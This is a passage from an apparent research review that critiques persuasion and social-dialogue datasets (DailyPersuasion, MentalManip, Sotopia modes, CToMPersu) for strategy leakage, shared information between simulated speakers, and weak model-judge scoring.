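where *I<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if GPT-4 prefers the first continuation after *j* further turns and 0 if it prefers the second, and the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* get smaller as the conversation goes on. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a reply that wins the first and third comparisons earns 0.7 and its rival earns 0.3. Further training makes PersuGPT more likely to produce the reply with the higher reward.

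The reward therefore depends on how the simulated persuadee responds. In Jin and colleagues' example, Jane wants her neighbour Peter to support an eco-tourism project in their village. Peter is still worried about the environment at the end of both continuations. GPT-4 selects the second, partly because Jane mentions more kinds of jobs and Peter says "I see your point" before he repeats his worry. A polite phrase from the user model thus helps determine what PersuGPT learns about persuasion. People agreed with GPT-4's choice in 85 of 100 such comparisons, but they were reading the same simulated replies. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their user model may lack the personality of a real person.

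ChatGPT chose PersuGPT's replies over GPT-4's 60.4% of the time, and human raters gave PersuGPT an average of 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for GPT-4. In each test, the model read part of a DailyPersuasion conversation and wrote one reply, and no persuadee responded to it. If the conversation breaks off just after a leaked cue, a model can look persuasive by responding to that cue.

The charity dialogues provide a partial check, because people wrote them. Raters scored the best version of PersuGPT at 3.57 on these dialogues and the original human persuaders at 3.45, though they were rating text, with no donations at stake. As PersuGPT was trained on more charity dialogues, its wording came closer to that of the human persuaders, but its win rate, as judged by ChatGPT, fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its general persuasiveness, or that ChatGPT's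 judgments favor its original style. If the second explanation is right, a high win rate partly reflects how closely a model's style matches DailyPersuasion.

The DailyPersuasion paper also reports that models trained on one area of the dataset did better in other areas than a model trained on the charity dialogues, and it presents this as evidence that the data are robust. But GPT-4 wrote both the training and test conversations, which gives models trained on its writing an advantage.

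### A test of theory of mind

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for theory of mind in what the paper calls real-life social situations. Its 525 dialogues come from DailyPersuasion, 15 from each area. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about what each person wants, believes and intends, which strategy the persuader will use next, and whether that strategy is effective.

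Leakage would make the question about the next strategy easier than it should be. In the printed example, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but she wants to go shopping. When Alice asks what makes the flowers special, the correct answer for Bob's next strategy is "Emphasize rarity". Two turns later she says she still wants to go shopping, and the correct answer is "Suggest shopping afterward". A model could get both right by matching words in Alice's last line to the options, without working out what she believes. Word matching does not always work, though, because between those two turns Alice doubts that the tour is worth giving up shopping for, and Bob moves on to the garden's history.

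None of these lines is clearly a leak, since Alice's wish to go shopping is her starting position. But a model might still score well without understanding Alice. GPT-4o chose the right strategy 73% of the time, compared with 87% for people and 25% for random guessing. Researchers could test how much of that score reflects an understanding of Alice by showing a model only her last line and the four options. If its score barely dropped, the rest of the conversation, including whatever it reveals about her mind, would have little effect on the result.

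The question about effectiveness has a different problem. Yu and colleagues note that the persuadee in these dialogues ends up agreeing to the proposal or considering it, so a model can do well by assuming that every attempt at persuasion will work. In the example, the answer key marks the garden's history as effective, although Alice replies that it sounds intriguing but she still wants to go shopping. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 96% on this question, while people scored 98%.

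Parts of the benchmark are hard. GPT-4o identified what the persuadee wanted 50% of the time, compared with 85% for people and about 70% for several much smaller models. GPT-4o had almost no trouble identifying what the persuader wanted, which is the stated goal and never changes.

DailyPersuasion remains in use. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) uses 1,000 of its scenarios. Two persuaders each write a reply at some point in an existing conversation, and OpenAI's o3 model judges which reply is better. The judge is much newer than GPT-4, but GPT-4 wrote the persuadee's lines. Zhang and Zhou took only the scenarios for their replacement dataset and generated new conversations with a separate model for each side.

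### Film scripts

Screenwriters were writing both sides of conversations long before language models did. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the examples of manipulation in *MentalManip* from film scripts, partly because they expected human writing to be richer and more varied than a model's. The 4,000 dialogues, each between two characters, come from a collection of 617 scripts.

A film script is also a dialogue written by one author, who knows what both characters want and how the scene ends. The victim's lines can therefore depend on a plan that the manipulator has not yet revealed. A skilled screenwriter can prevent this and may work hard to keep the victim convincingly unaware. GPT-4's prompt did not include this instruction. But the scene also has to make sense to an audience, and manipulation that viewers don't notice is of little use to the plot, so film manipulators may be more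 obvious than real ones.

In conversation, people unconsciously match each other's use of small words such as "the". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, looked for this habit in film scripts, where the author invents both speakers and gains none of the social benefits of fitting in. They found that the characters do it too. The characters are matching words that have already been spoken, so this is not strategy leakage. But it shows that a dialogue written by one person can reproduce the habits of real speech very closely, which is another reason not to rely on whether a dialogue sounds natural.

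The way Wang, Yang and colleagues selected their dialogues may have made the manipulation even more obvious. Manipulation is rare in conversation, so they first searched the scripts for 175 stock phrases, such as "nobody cares about me". They also trained a classifier on 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, though they judged only 464 of these to be manipulative themselves. Manipulation that uses none of the stock phrases, and that GPT-4 tends to miss, was less likely to enter the dataset. Three students then labelled each of the 4,000 dialogues, and all three agreed on whether the dialogue was manipulative in 2,915 cases.

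Single authorship matters less in MentalManip than in DailyPersuasion, because MentalManip tests whether a model can recognise manipulation, and a scripted threat is still recognisable as a threat. It would matter more if someone used the scripts to study which techniques work, since the writer decides when the victim gives in. Wang, Yang and colleagues also define manipulation broadly, as any use of language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the speaker's benefit, and their list of techniques includes "persuasion or seduction". An honest salesman who talks a customer into a good purchase could count as manipulative under this definition.

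Characters in films may not talk the way people do, and two datasets from 2025 try to get closer to real speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* uses conversations from reality shows, often among several people. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* collects 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences that scripts tend to leave out. Conversations in unscripted videos should avoid the problems of a single author, because each speaker has their own thoughts and intentions. This is less certain for reality shows, because producers can set up situations and choose what to broadcast. In both datasets, annotators still have to infer from the words alone whether a speaker meant to manipulate anyone.

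## How shared information inflates measured social skill

Jin and colleagues checked whether their single-author dialogues sounded natural, but not whether the characters got what they wanted too easily. In *Is this the real life?* (2024), Zhou, Su and colleagues tested this by running the same social situations in three ways that differed in what each character knew. The characters did best when one model had all the information.

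### Three ways to run a conversation

The situations come from Sotopia, a set of scenarios in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. In one, two strangers, Donovan and Benjamin, meet at a party and try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of five friends, with their hobbies and employers, and Jacob is the only name on both lists. The prompt tells them not to simply list the names. In another, a buyer and a seller bargain over an item on Craigslist, a classified ads website.

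In the mode Zhou and colleagues call Agents, one copy of a model plays Donovan and another plays Benjamin, and each copy receives only its own character's goal and list. In Script mode, a single model receives both goals and both lists and writes the whole conversation, much as GPT-4 wrote DailyPersuasion. Mindreaders mode uses two copies again, but each also receives the other's goal and list.

The third mode helps separate two advantages of a single author, which has both characters' information and controls what both of them do. Mindreading agents have the same information, but neither can make the other cooperate.

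The researchers used 90 scenarios and ran 450 simulations for each model and mode. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an openly available model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how fully the characters achieved their goals.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (each sees only its own information) | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders (each also sees the other's) | 7.45 | 8.30 |
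| Script (one model writes both sides) | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Letting each agent see the other's information closes about a third of the gap between separate agents and a single author for GPT-3.5, and almost nine-tenths of it for Mixtral.

The order of the three modes stayed the same when the characters had names but no life stories. This check matters because the paper's example prompt for Agents mode hides Benjamin's goal and friends from Donovan but includes Benjamin's secret, that he comes from a rich oil family. Characters with only a name have no such secret to reveal, and the gap between separate agents and a single author was at least as large for them (1.50 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.14 for Mixtral).

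### Finding a friend and agreeing on a price

In the party scenario, Zhou and colleagues measured how far into the conversation the shared friend's name first came up, from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The average was 0.13 in single-author dialogues and 0.39 in dialogues between separate agents, or roughly the third and eighth turns of a 20-turn conversation.

In the single-author example, Donovan makes small talk and then asks, "do you know Jacob?" Donovan has five friends to choose from, so if he couldn't see Benjamin's list, he would have only a one-in-five chance of naming the right one first.

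A character can mention the right name early without knowing too much. In the example with separate agents, Benjamin ignores his instructions and lists all five of his friends' names near the start, including Jacob's, although he doesn't know which name matters. Cases like this lower the average for separate agents, so the effect of shared knowledge may be larger than the difference between the two averages.

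Mindreading agents also name the friend early, and in cooperative scenarios like this one their goal scores come close to the single author's. Donovan and Benjamin want the same thing and lack only one fact, so showing them that fact solves their problem.

Bargainers who know each other's goals still have to agree on a price. Suppose a seller wants $150 for a bicycle and the buyer wants to pay $100. Even if each can see the other's target, each still wants the other to give way. A single author writing both sides has no stake in the price and can have them settle at $125. GPT-4 judged that 94% of the single-author dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 30% of those between separate agents.

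Some of that difference may come from the instructions. Each separate agent is told to try its best to achieve its own goal, and that it may leave if it loses patience or finds the conversation uninteresting. The single author's prompt lists leaving as a possible action but gives no reasons for it. The Mindreaders prompt has the same wording as the Agents prompt, so results from this third mode can't be used to measure the effect of the instructions.

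A deal also does not show that anyone bargained well. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf, warns that an agreement does not prove the agent represented the user faithfully. Among its 17 models, though, those that made more deals also tended to represent their users better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Deal rates can therefore be informative when every model bargains under the same conditions. The conditions differ between Agents and Script mode, so a higher deal rate in one mode may only mean that its characters are more agreeable.

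### What a model learns from single-author dialogues

Next, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the Script conversations and ran it again in Agents mode. During training, the model had to produce each line from the information that speaker would have in Agents mode: the scenario, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far. But the lines had been written with more information than that, so the model was sometimes trained to produce lines that made sense only with information it didn't have.

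After training, the model's average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, about two-thirds of the way to the single author's score. Graduate students judged its conversations to be as natural as the single-author ones. From these results alone, the training would seem to have taught the model social skill.

The results for individual tasks make this doubtful. In bargaining, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%, almost exactly the rate in the single-author dialogues. A model can reach that rate by copying buyers and sellers who nearly always agree, without learning to negotiate.

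In cooperative scenarios, where the characters had to find something out, the training barely helped. In the party example, the trained model asks whether Benjamin knows Chris. He doesn't, so it describes Chris and then tries Demetrius. It has copied the single author's habit of confidently naming a friend, but it can't see the second list of friends that made the habit work. Donovan would have done much better to ask whether Benjamin knew anyone at the company where four of Donovan's friends work, because Jacob is the only one of Benjamin's friends who works there.

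PersuGPT may have picked up similar habits from DailyPersuasion. It could have learned to open with an appeal that happens to suit the persuadee, and its simulated persuadee could have learned to give in. Jin and colleagues' single-reply tests would not reveal either habit.

### From bargaining to persuasion

Persuasion often combines the two tasks. Dan has to find out that Ruth wants a story to tell her mother, which is like finding the mutual friend, and he has to get her to give up the cathedral, which is more like bargaining. Showing Dan Ruth's mental state would help him with the first task. Having one author write both characters could make the second task too easy as well.

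An agreeable partner may distort persuasion scores more than bargaining scores. If a persuadee gives in too easily, the benchmark credits the result entirely to the persuader's skill, whereas a buyer and seller who settle too easily both get credit for the deal.

The size of the effect may be quite different in persuasion, because GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models and most of the tasks were not about changing anyone's mind. The scores also came from GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may favour certain styles of language. When GPT-3.5 generated the dialogues, GPT-4 gave the separate agents and the single author the same average believability score (9.35 out of 10), although people found the single-author dialogues more natural. The position of Jacob's name is stronger evidence, because finding a name in a transcript does not require judging quality.

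The three modes also can't isolate strategy leakage, because Mindreading agents see each other's private information. A persuasion study would need to compare conversations where only the persuader sees the persuadee's mental state, only the persuadee sees the persuader's strategies, both see the other's information, and neither does. If persuasion rose when only the persuadee could see the strategies, that would show that leakage inflates the persuader's score.

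### Repetitions with newer models

*Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition, using the same 90 scenarios with new characters and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A single author again did better than separate agents, with a model judge scoring goal completion at 8.87 for the single author and 6.54 for the agents. The study did not include mindreading agents, but it did test separate agents with a module that infers the other character's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and chooses among several possible replies. The module raised their score to 7.92, so some of the single author's advantage can be recovered without access to private information.

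The single author also gave away more secrets. In one example, Kai tells Chen that he has "a personal situation", and Chen replies, "Family comes first", although Kai has not mentioned his family.

The advantage in goal completion almost disappeared when people did the scoring. Twenty-two raters gave the single author 3.82 out of 5 for achieving goals and the separate agents 3.76. As a share of the full scale, the gap was about 23% for the model judge and 1.5% for people. The raters read dialogues from only three situations, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the human scores are a good reason to be cautious about the model judge's gap. When asked for an overall preference, the raters still chose the single author's dialogues more often than the separate agents' (40.5% against 23.5%).

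Neither study shows how often real people would succeed in the same situations, so a deal rate of 30% might be as unrealistic as one of 94%. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison, but for counselling. It used GPT-4o and two 2025 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate conversations between a distressed patient and a counsellor. Another model labelled the patient's emotions.

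In the first round, the patient ended in a positive mood in 48.3% of single-author conversations and 7.2% of conversations between separate agents. In a later round with more control over topic and length, the figures were 60.8% and 19.5%. The difference is in the same direction as in the bargaining result. But 67.3% of real conversations between people in distress and crowdworkers trained to support them ended positively, so the single-author rate was much closer to the human rate.

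The separate agents' instructions help to explain why their conversations were so gloomy. The patient was told to doubt suggestions and to stay with the emotion instead of jumping to solutions. The agents also often failed to end the conversation, and the patient sometimes started talking like the counsellor. SimPsyDial, another dataset that Gong and colleagues examined, also uses separate agents, but towards the end its counsellor asks the patient to sum up what has improved, and 84.2% of its conversations end positively. Conversations between separate agents can evidently end well or badly, depending on the prompts.

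A realistic ending doesn't mean that the patient was responding to the counsellor. To test this, Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's strategy helps to predict the patient's next state:

I(*X*; *Y*′ | *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*, *y*′) log<sub>2</sub> [p(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / p(*y*′ | *y*)]

Here *X* is the counsellor's strategy, *Y* is the patient's current level of distress (low, medium or high), and *Y*′ is the level at her next turn. The result is zero if knowing the strategy doesn't improve the prediction of *Y*′. They then shuffled the strategies among moments with the same level of distress in the same fifth of the conversation, recalculated the result, and subtracted it from the original. Without this step, a patient who always cheers up near the end would seem to respond to a counsellor who always gives advice near the end.

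The human conversations scored 0.039 bits, and single-author conversations from GPT-4o scored 0.007. Telling GPT-4o to make the patient react to the counsellor's last message raised its score only to 0.013. The same instruction did little for newer models, with GPT-6.1 Sol going from 0.010 to 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.009 to 0.012. Conversations between separate agents also scored lower than the human ones. The same weakness would be serious in a persuasion dataset. If a persuadee softens because the conversation is nearly over, nobody can learn from the conversation which appeal would soften her.

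No one seems to have rerun all three modes with models from 2025 or 2026. Several narrower studies cover parts of the comparison, and they disagree about which dialogues are more natural. In *Wizard of Shopping* (2025), human raters preferred single-author shopping conversations, as people did in the two Sotopia studies. But in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025), a model judge asked which of two interviews looked less like AI chose the two-agent interview up to ten times as often as the single-author one. The difference may come from using a model as the judge, or from the task, since a job interview already gives each speaker a clear role.

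Separate prompts also don't guarantee that private information stays private. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models revealed more sensitive information in conversations between two agents, and that leakage rose by up to three times between one turn and six. The information passes through the conversation itself, so this isn't strategy leakage. But if a simulated persuadee volunteered its private beliefs, the persuader would have very little left to infer.

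### The simulation card

Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much each agent in a simulation knows and justify the choice. They had found it hard to establish what agents knew in published simulations. They had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, to learn which mode it used, and found that an early version worked much like Script mode.

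Their proposed "simulation card" is a short form published with a simulation and based on developers' model cards. It records whether one agent or several produced the dialogue, whether they had different information, what kind of model played them and whether people took part. It also covers the intended use, measures of success, ethical concerns and caveats. For DailyPersuasion, the card would record that one model wrote both sides and knew everything. For PersuasionForGood, it would record that two people wrote the dialogue and only the persuader saw the strategy tips.

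The card doesn't appear to have become standard in persuasion research, although some later papers give the same information in other forms. Zhang and Zhou state exactly what each side can see, since their dataset depends on it. Gong and colleagues' table of counselling datasets serves nearly the same purpose as the card. For almost every dataset, it lists who wrote each side of the conversation and whether the same process produced both.

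The card lacks a field for how the training data were written. It would correctly list the GPT-3.5 model trained on Script conversations as a fine-tuned model in a simulation with separate agents and private information. A reader could not tell from that entry that the model had learned to agree from conversations in which one author controlled both characters. The entry for PersuGPT's simulated persuadee, which learned from DailyPersuasion, would have the same problem.

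## Generating dialogues with separate agents

When one model writes both sides of a dialogue, the persuadee can know too much. An obvious remedy is to use a separate model for the persuadee. Zhang and Zhou built a pipeline called ToMMA that does this, and used it to produce CToMPersu, a dataset of 6,275 dialogues in 35 areas of life. The first of their paper's two versions includes the prompts, compares CToMPersu with DailyPersuasion and PersuasionForGood, and tests three models as live persuaders. The later version adds a direct check for leakage.

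ToMMA stops the persuadee from seeing the persuader's strategies, but it lets information about the persuadee reach the persuader. The first version's prompts also determine in advance how each conversation ends.

### Belief and desire

ToMMA relies on an idea called causal theory of mind, which Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, illustrate with the post-office example. Let *B* be 1 if their character Anne believes the post office is open and 0 if she doesn't, and let *D* be 1 if she wants to send something and 0 if she doesn't. Then

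Anne goes = *B* × *D*

where 1 means that she goes. To keep her at home, someone has to turn only one of the two into 0. To make her go, both have to be 1. If she already has a package to send, telling her that the post office is open is enough, so a persuader has to supply both only when both are missing.

Wu and colleagues tested whether people plan this way. Eighty adults watched cartoon stories about animals, such as a monkey that likes grapes but loves bananas. To bring the monkey to a chair, they could put grapes on the chair, which changes what it believes is there, or remove the bananas that were elsewhere, which makes it want the grapes. One adviser said they had to do both, and another said one was enough. The adults chose both in 89% of the cases where they had to get an animal to act and in 53% of the cases where they had to stop it. Children aged eight to ten showed a similar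 gap, but children aged five to seven did not.

Zhang and Zhou rely heavily on this result. They argue that people use theory of mind in every conversation, so real persuasion should follow the same pattern and a dialogue that breaks it is unrealistic. But the adults in the experiment were moving snacks around for a cartoon monkey and didn't have to persuade anyone, so the result shows that people understand the pattern but not that their conversations follow it.

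### Inventing what the persuadee thinks

ToMMA starts with 6,257 scenarios from DailyPersuasion. In one of them, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming, and Bob has farmed in the traditional way for years. GPT-4o names what Bob would rather do, which Zhang and Zhou call the preventative behaviour, and what Alice wants him to do, the generative behaviour. "Competing plan" and "proposal" are plainer names. GPT-4o then writes one belief and one desire for each:

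| | Bob's belief | Bob's desire |
|---|---|---|
| Competing plan: traditional farming | It has been reliable for years | To keep his proven routine |
| Proposal: vertical farming | It might be risky and lose him money | To improve his efficiency and yield |

If the persuadee has nothing else in mind, GPT-4o writes "None" for the competing plan.

ToMMA leaves out DailyPersuasion's lists of strategies. Alice, the persuader, works out each appeal during the conversation, so no list can shape the beliefs of Bob, the persuadee. The proposal still shapes them, because GPT-4o is given Alice's goal when it writes Bob's beliefs and desires. The instructions require Bob to have a desire that supports the proposal, since Zhang and Zhou think persuasion would otherwise have no starting point. When Alice proposes vertical farming, for example, Bob wants the higher yields it promises, whereas many real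 farmers would rather work less or retire.

This also removes half of the task that causal theory of mind describes. Bob already wants a better yield, and his doubt that vertical farming will provide it is another belief. Alice only has to change two of his beliefs, so a model that learns from CToMPersu will get little practice at creating a desire.

### Four rounds with a timetable

One agent now plays Bob and another plays Alice. Bob's agent sees the scenario, his mental state and the conversation. Alice's agent sees the scenario, the conversation and the name of his competing plan, but not his reasons for it. The first version fixes the length at four rounds, or three if the persuadee has no competing plan, and gives each line its own prompt:

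1. Alice asks why Bob prefers traditional methods, without mentioning any benefits of her own proposal. Bob states his belief and his desire about traditional farming.
2. Alice picks one of the two and either disputes it or says that vertical farming would serve it as well. Bob says he is worried about losses.
3. Alice suggests starting small. Bob asks whether vertical farming can really improve his yield.
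4. Alice says that it can. Bob agrees to set up a small system.

After each of Bob's first three replies, Alice's agent writes down a guess about his mental state, which is rarely hard. GPT-4o wrote in its notes that traditional methods "have been reliable and successful for years", and Bob uses the same words in his first reply, so Alice's agent can get full marks by copying them. Zhang and Zhou defend this openness by arguing that the two parties want to settle a question rather than win a debate, though they acknowledge that some people hide their thoughts. Ruth, for example, might not tell Dan that she wants a story for her mother until he asked twice.

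Bob's instructions for the third round include the premise that he has let go of his old plan and that Alice has already calmed his fears. These instructions would have been the same even if she had ignored his worry about losses. For the last round, Zhang and Zhou tell him to show willingness and end the conversation. His agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether Alice's arguments were any good.

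Under the strict definition, this persuadee doesn't leak strategies, because Bob's agent never sees Alice's plans and can respond only to his own mind and what she has said. But Zhang and Zhou's broader complaint about DailyPersuasion was that each of the persuadee's questions set up the persuader's next argument, and the timetable here has the same effect. Bob raises a worry in the round before Alice is prompted to answer one, and mentions a desire in the round before she is prompted to satisfy one. A real neighbour might bring up the money first, drop it, and come back to it at the end.

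### An observer who knows the answer

Even with such a forthcoming persuadee, the persuader sometimes guesses wrong. Zhang and Zhou therefore added a third agent, the observer, which reads the persuader's guess and tells it what to fix. In their example, the persuadee hopes to relax and mentions staying within budget. The persuader has already dealt with the budget, but still includes it in its guess about what the persuadee wants and then talks mostly about money. After the observer's advice, the persuader focuses on relaxation.

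The observer's prompt includes the persuadee's true mental state. Its advice therefore carries private information from the persuadee to the persuader, who is supposed to be blind to it. Let *S* be the scenario, *H* the conversation so far, *M* the persuadee's mental state and *r* the persuader's next turn. A blind persuader would have to satisfy

P(*r* | *S*, *H*, *M*) = P(*r* | *S*, *H*)

for every possible *r*. Once we know what has been said, learning the persuadee's private thoughts shouldn't help us predict the persuader's reply. With the observer in place, it can. Suppose two persuadees have said exactly the same things so far, but one secretly cares most about relaxing and the other about money. The observer would give different advice in the two cases, and the persuader's replies would differ too.

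So the "double-blind" condition doesn't hold for the persuader. This matters most for training, because a model trained on the corrected lines learns to respond as if it had been told what the persuadee thinks, and it won't have that information with a real person. GPT-3.5 had the same problem after Zhou and colleagues trained it on single-author conversations, and it confidently named the wrong friend.

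One fix is to show the observer only what the persuader can see. This might have been enough in the budget example, because the conversation already showed that the money question was settled. A weaker fix is to have the observer reject wrong guesses without explaining why, since the persuader could still learn the answer by guessing until the observer accepts one. The first version gives only one example as evidence that the observer helps and doesn't compare dialogues made with and without it, so it is hard to tell how many lines the observer changed or whether the changes improved them.

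### Scoring a dialogue with G × P

Zhang and Zhou also turn causal theory of mind into a score. A model judge works out the persuadee's beliefs and desires, and then decides whether the persuader dealt with them. The score for a dialogue is

causal score = *G* × *P*

*G* is 1 if the persuader has met the persuadee's concerns about the proposal, and *P* is 1 if the persuader has dealt with the competing plan. Otherwise each is 0. A dialogue counts as a success only if both are 1.

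Alice's conversation with Bob passes. She tells him he can carry on with traditional farming alongside the new system, which addresses his competing plan, so *P* = 1. She answers his fear of losses with a small trial and his question about yields with a claim about efficient use of space, so *G* = 1. The score is 1 × 1 = 1. Alice offers no evidence for the higher yields, but the score depends only on whether she addressed the point.

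In a shorter conversation, Dan tells Ruth that the queue at the cathedral is two hours long, and she gives up on the cathedral, so *P* = 1. He then praises the monastery's silence but never mentions the bus ride that worries her or the story she wants to bring home. Ruth says, "Fine, let's go." Dan has not addressed her concerns about the monastery, so *G* = 0 and the score is 1 × 0 = 0, even though she agreed.

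If Ruth backs out at the bus stop, the causal score of zero reflected something that her answer concealed. If she gets on the bus, Dan succeeded and the score is wrong, because people can be persuaded by things that have nothing to do with their original reasons.

The formula also needs a rule for persuadees with no competing plan, because *P* then has nothing to measure, but the first version doesn't state one. Setting *P* to 0 would fail these dialogues however well they went. Setting it to 1 makes more sense, but the score would then depend only on *G*, which gives an advantage to any dataset in which many persuadees have no plan.

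### Comparing three datasets

GPT-3.5 judged dialogues from all three datasets. For the direct judgement, it read each dialogue in the role of the persuadee and judged whether the dialogue persuaded the persuadee. The first version of the paper reports these results and the causal score, and the later version reports the leakage check. All figures are percentages.

| | PersuasionForGood | DailyPersuasion | CToMPersu |
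|---|---|---|---|
| Judged persuaded directly | 88.87 | 90.75 | 90.82 |
| Passed the causal score | 79.87 | 54.80 | 82.02 |
| Passed the leakage check | 97.77 | 78.57 | 95.56 |

The three sets of dialogues have almost the same success rate under the direct judgement. The causal score lowers that rate by 9 points for the human dialogues, 8.8 for CToMPersu and 35.95 for DailyPersuasion. Zhang and Zhou conclude that, by human standards, many of DailyPersuasion's persuadees remain unconvinced, and that CToMPersu is much closer to real conversation.

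The first conclusion is plausible. In the investment dialogue, the persuadee never gives a reason for preferring the shopping mall, so the persuader has nothing to answer. The second conclusion is weaker, because Zhang and Zhou designed CToMPersu around the same checklist that the score uses. The prompts instruct the persuadee to state each concern and the persuader to answer it. The causal score therefore mostly measures whether the agents followed these instructions, and about 18% of the dialogues still failed.

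The test may also have been easier for PersuasionForGood. Most people in a paid chat about a charity have no competing plan, except perhaps to keep their money. If the judge had given all of them *P* = 0, the corpus could not have scored 79.87%, so the judge must have passed many of them on that part or supplied a plan for them. Comparing DailyPersuasion with CToMPersu is fairer because both use the same pool of scenarios.

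Both scores look too high as measures of whether anyone was persuaded. Only 54% of the persuadees in PersuasionForGood donated. If the judged dialogues were typical of the corpus, the causal score marked at least a quarter of them as successes even though the persuadee gave nothing. The corpus records who donated, so researchers could check whether the causal score separates donors from non-donors better than the direct judgement does. If it does, that would support the score much better than its agreement with a theory. The check would also help show how well model judges match people more generally.

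### What the leakage check can tell us

The leakage check failed 2.23% of the charity dialogues, 21.43% of DailyPersuasion's and 4.44% of CToMPersu's.

The persuadees in the charity dialogues could not see their partners' plans, so every failure among those dialogues should be a false alarm. The checker therefore flags about 2% of dialogues with no leakage. Some persuadees may have seen the strategy tips as persuaders in earlier dialogues, since 1,285 workers filled the study's 2,034 places and some took part more than once. They still couldn't know what their current partner intended to say.

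That figure gives a rough way to correct the others. Let λ be the true share of dialogues with leakage, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

share flagged = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*f*

With *f* = 2.23% and a checker that catches every leak, the true leak rate would be 19.6% for DailyPersuasion and 2.3% for CToMPersu. If the checker catches only half of the leaks, the rates would be about 40% and 4.6%. DailyPersuasion has the higher rate either way, but the estimates depend heavily on *s*, the share of leaks the checker catches. The charity dialogues can't be used to estimate *s* because they contain no leaks. Researchers could estimate it by planting leaks in clean dialogues and counting how many the checker finds.

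The false-alarm rate may differ between datasets too. Simulated persuadees stick to the subject more than real people do, so their objections will more often happen to fit what the persuader says next. CToMPersu offers a second estimate. Its persuadees also had no access to the persuader's plans, so all of its flags may be false alarms or reactions to the timetable. Using its flag rate of 4.44% for *f* lowers DailyPersuasion's rate only to 17.8%, still assuming a checker that catches every leak. False alarms would have to be several times more common in DailyPersuasion than in CToMPersu to explain most of DailyPersuasion's failures.

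The leakage check is therefore the best evidence that separate agents help. But it is unlikely to detect the observer's contribution, because in a finished transcript, a persuader who has received hints about the persuadee's mind looks just like a perceptive one.

### The live test

In the first version, Zhang and Zhou also gave a GPT-4o persuadee a mental state from the dataset and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o try to persuade it. A model judge rated each persuader from 1 to 10 for general persuasiveness and decided whether the conversation passed each part of the causal score.

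| Persuader | General persuasiveness | Passed on competing plan (*P*) | Passed on proposal (*G*) | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.87 | 33.14% | 28.38% | 15.05% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.08 | 37.71% | 16.76% | 12.57% |
| GPT-4o | 8.06 | 42.67% | 17.90% | 13.33% |

All three models received general ratings of around 8 out of 10, yet roughly 85% of the conversations failed. For the general rating, the judge considers whether a reply *aims* to change the persuadee's mind, so a high rating is better evidence that the models try to persuade than that they succeed. The ratings also differ little between models, with only 0.21 points between the highest and the lowest.

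GPT-3.5, the oldest model, ranks first by causal success, but its lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance. The percentages match whole numbers of conversations out of 525, which would mean 79 successes for GPT-3.5 and 70 for GPT-4o.

The differences on the separate parts are larger and harder to dismiss. GPT-4o more often talked the persuadee out of the competing plan, while GPT-3.5 more often met the concerns about the proposal. Zhang and Zhou suggest that GPT-3.5 may be better at getting people to act, but they also mention the prompts and the limited number of turns as possible explanations. The turn limit seems worth testing first, because if GPT-4o spends longer on the competing plan, it may run out of turns before it gets to the proposal. Longer conversations would show whether it catches up.

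The drop from 82.02% in the dataset to about 13–15% in the live test is more striking than any difference between the models. Zhang and Zhou see it as a sign that models struggle to infer and change another party's mental state "without explicit prompting". That may be right, but the drop also suggests that much of the dataset's success came from the step-by-step prompts, the observer and a persuadee instructed to agree. The live test changes several of these at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

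### Separate speakers with little to hide

Giving each role to a separate agent does not by itself create private information. *Communication is All You Need* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses more agents than ToMMA, but it is designed to produce fluent and varied dialogue, and its speakers have little private information.

The persuader's instructions might be to convince the other party to pick flowers in a cemetery. The persuadee's instructions are to keep believing that people shouldn't, and to change the persuader's mind if possible. Neither has private beliefs and desires for the other to discover. The persuader also has no strategies planned in advance, except in experiments where the researchers tell a speaker to use only logic or only emotion. The design avoids the fault in DailyPersuasion because there is no list of strategies for the persuadee to leak, but it leaves the persuader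 hardly anything to infer beyond what the persuadee says.

Five more agents work on the text:

- A quality monitor sends back lines that are incomplete, repetitive or off topic.
- A language refiner removes polite filler such as "I understand your concerns".
- An annotator scores how far each speaker has moved from their original position, from 0 to 1.
- A global regulator checks that changes of mind follow from what came before, asks for new strategies when a speaker repeats one, and decides when to stop.
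- A postprocessor rewrites the finished dialogue so that it flows better, and adjusts the annotator's scores to match.

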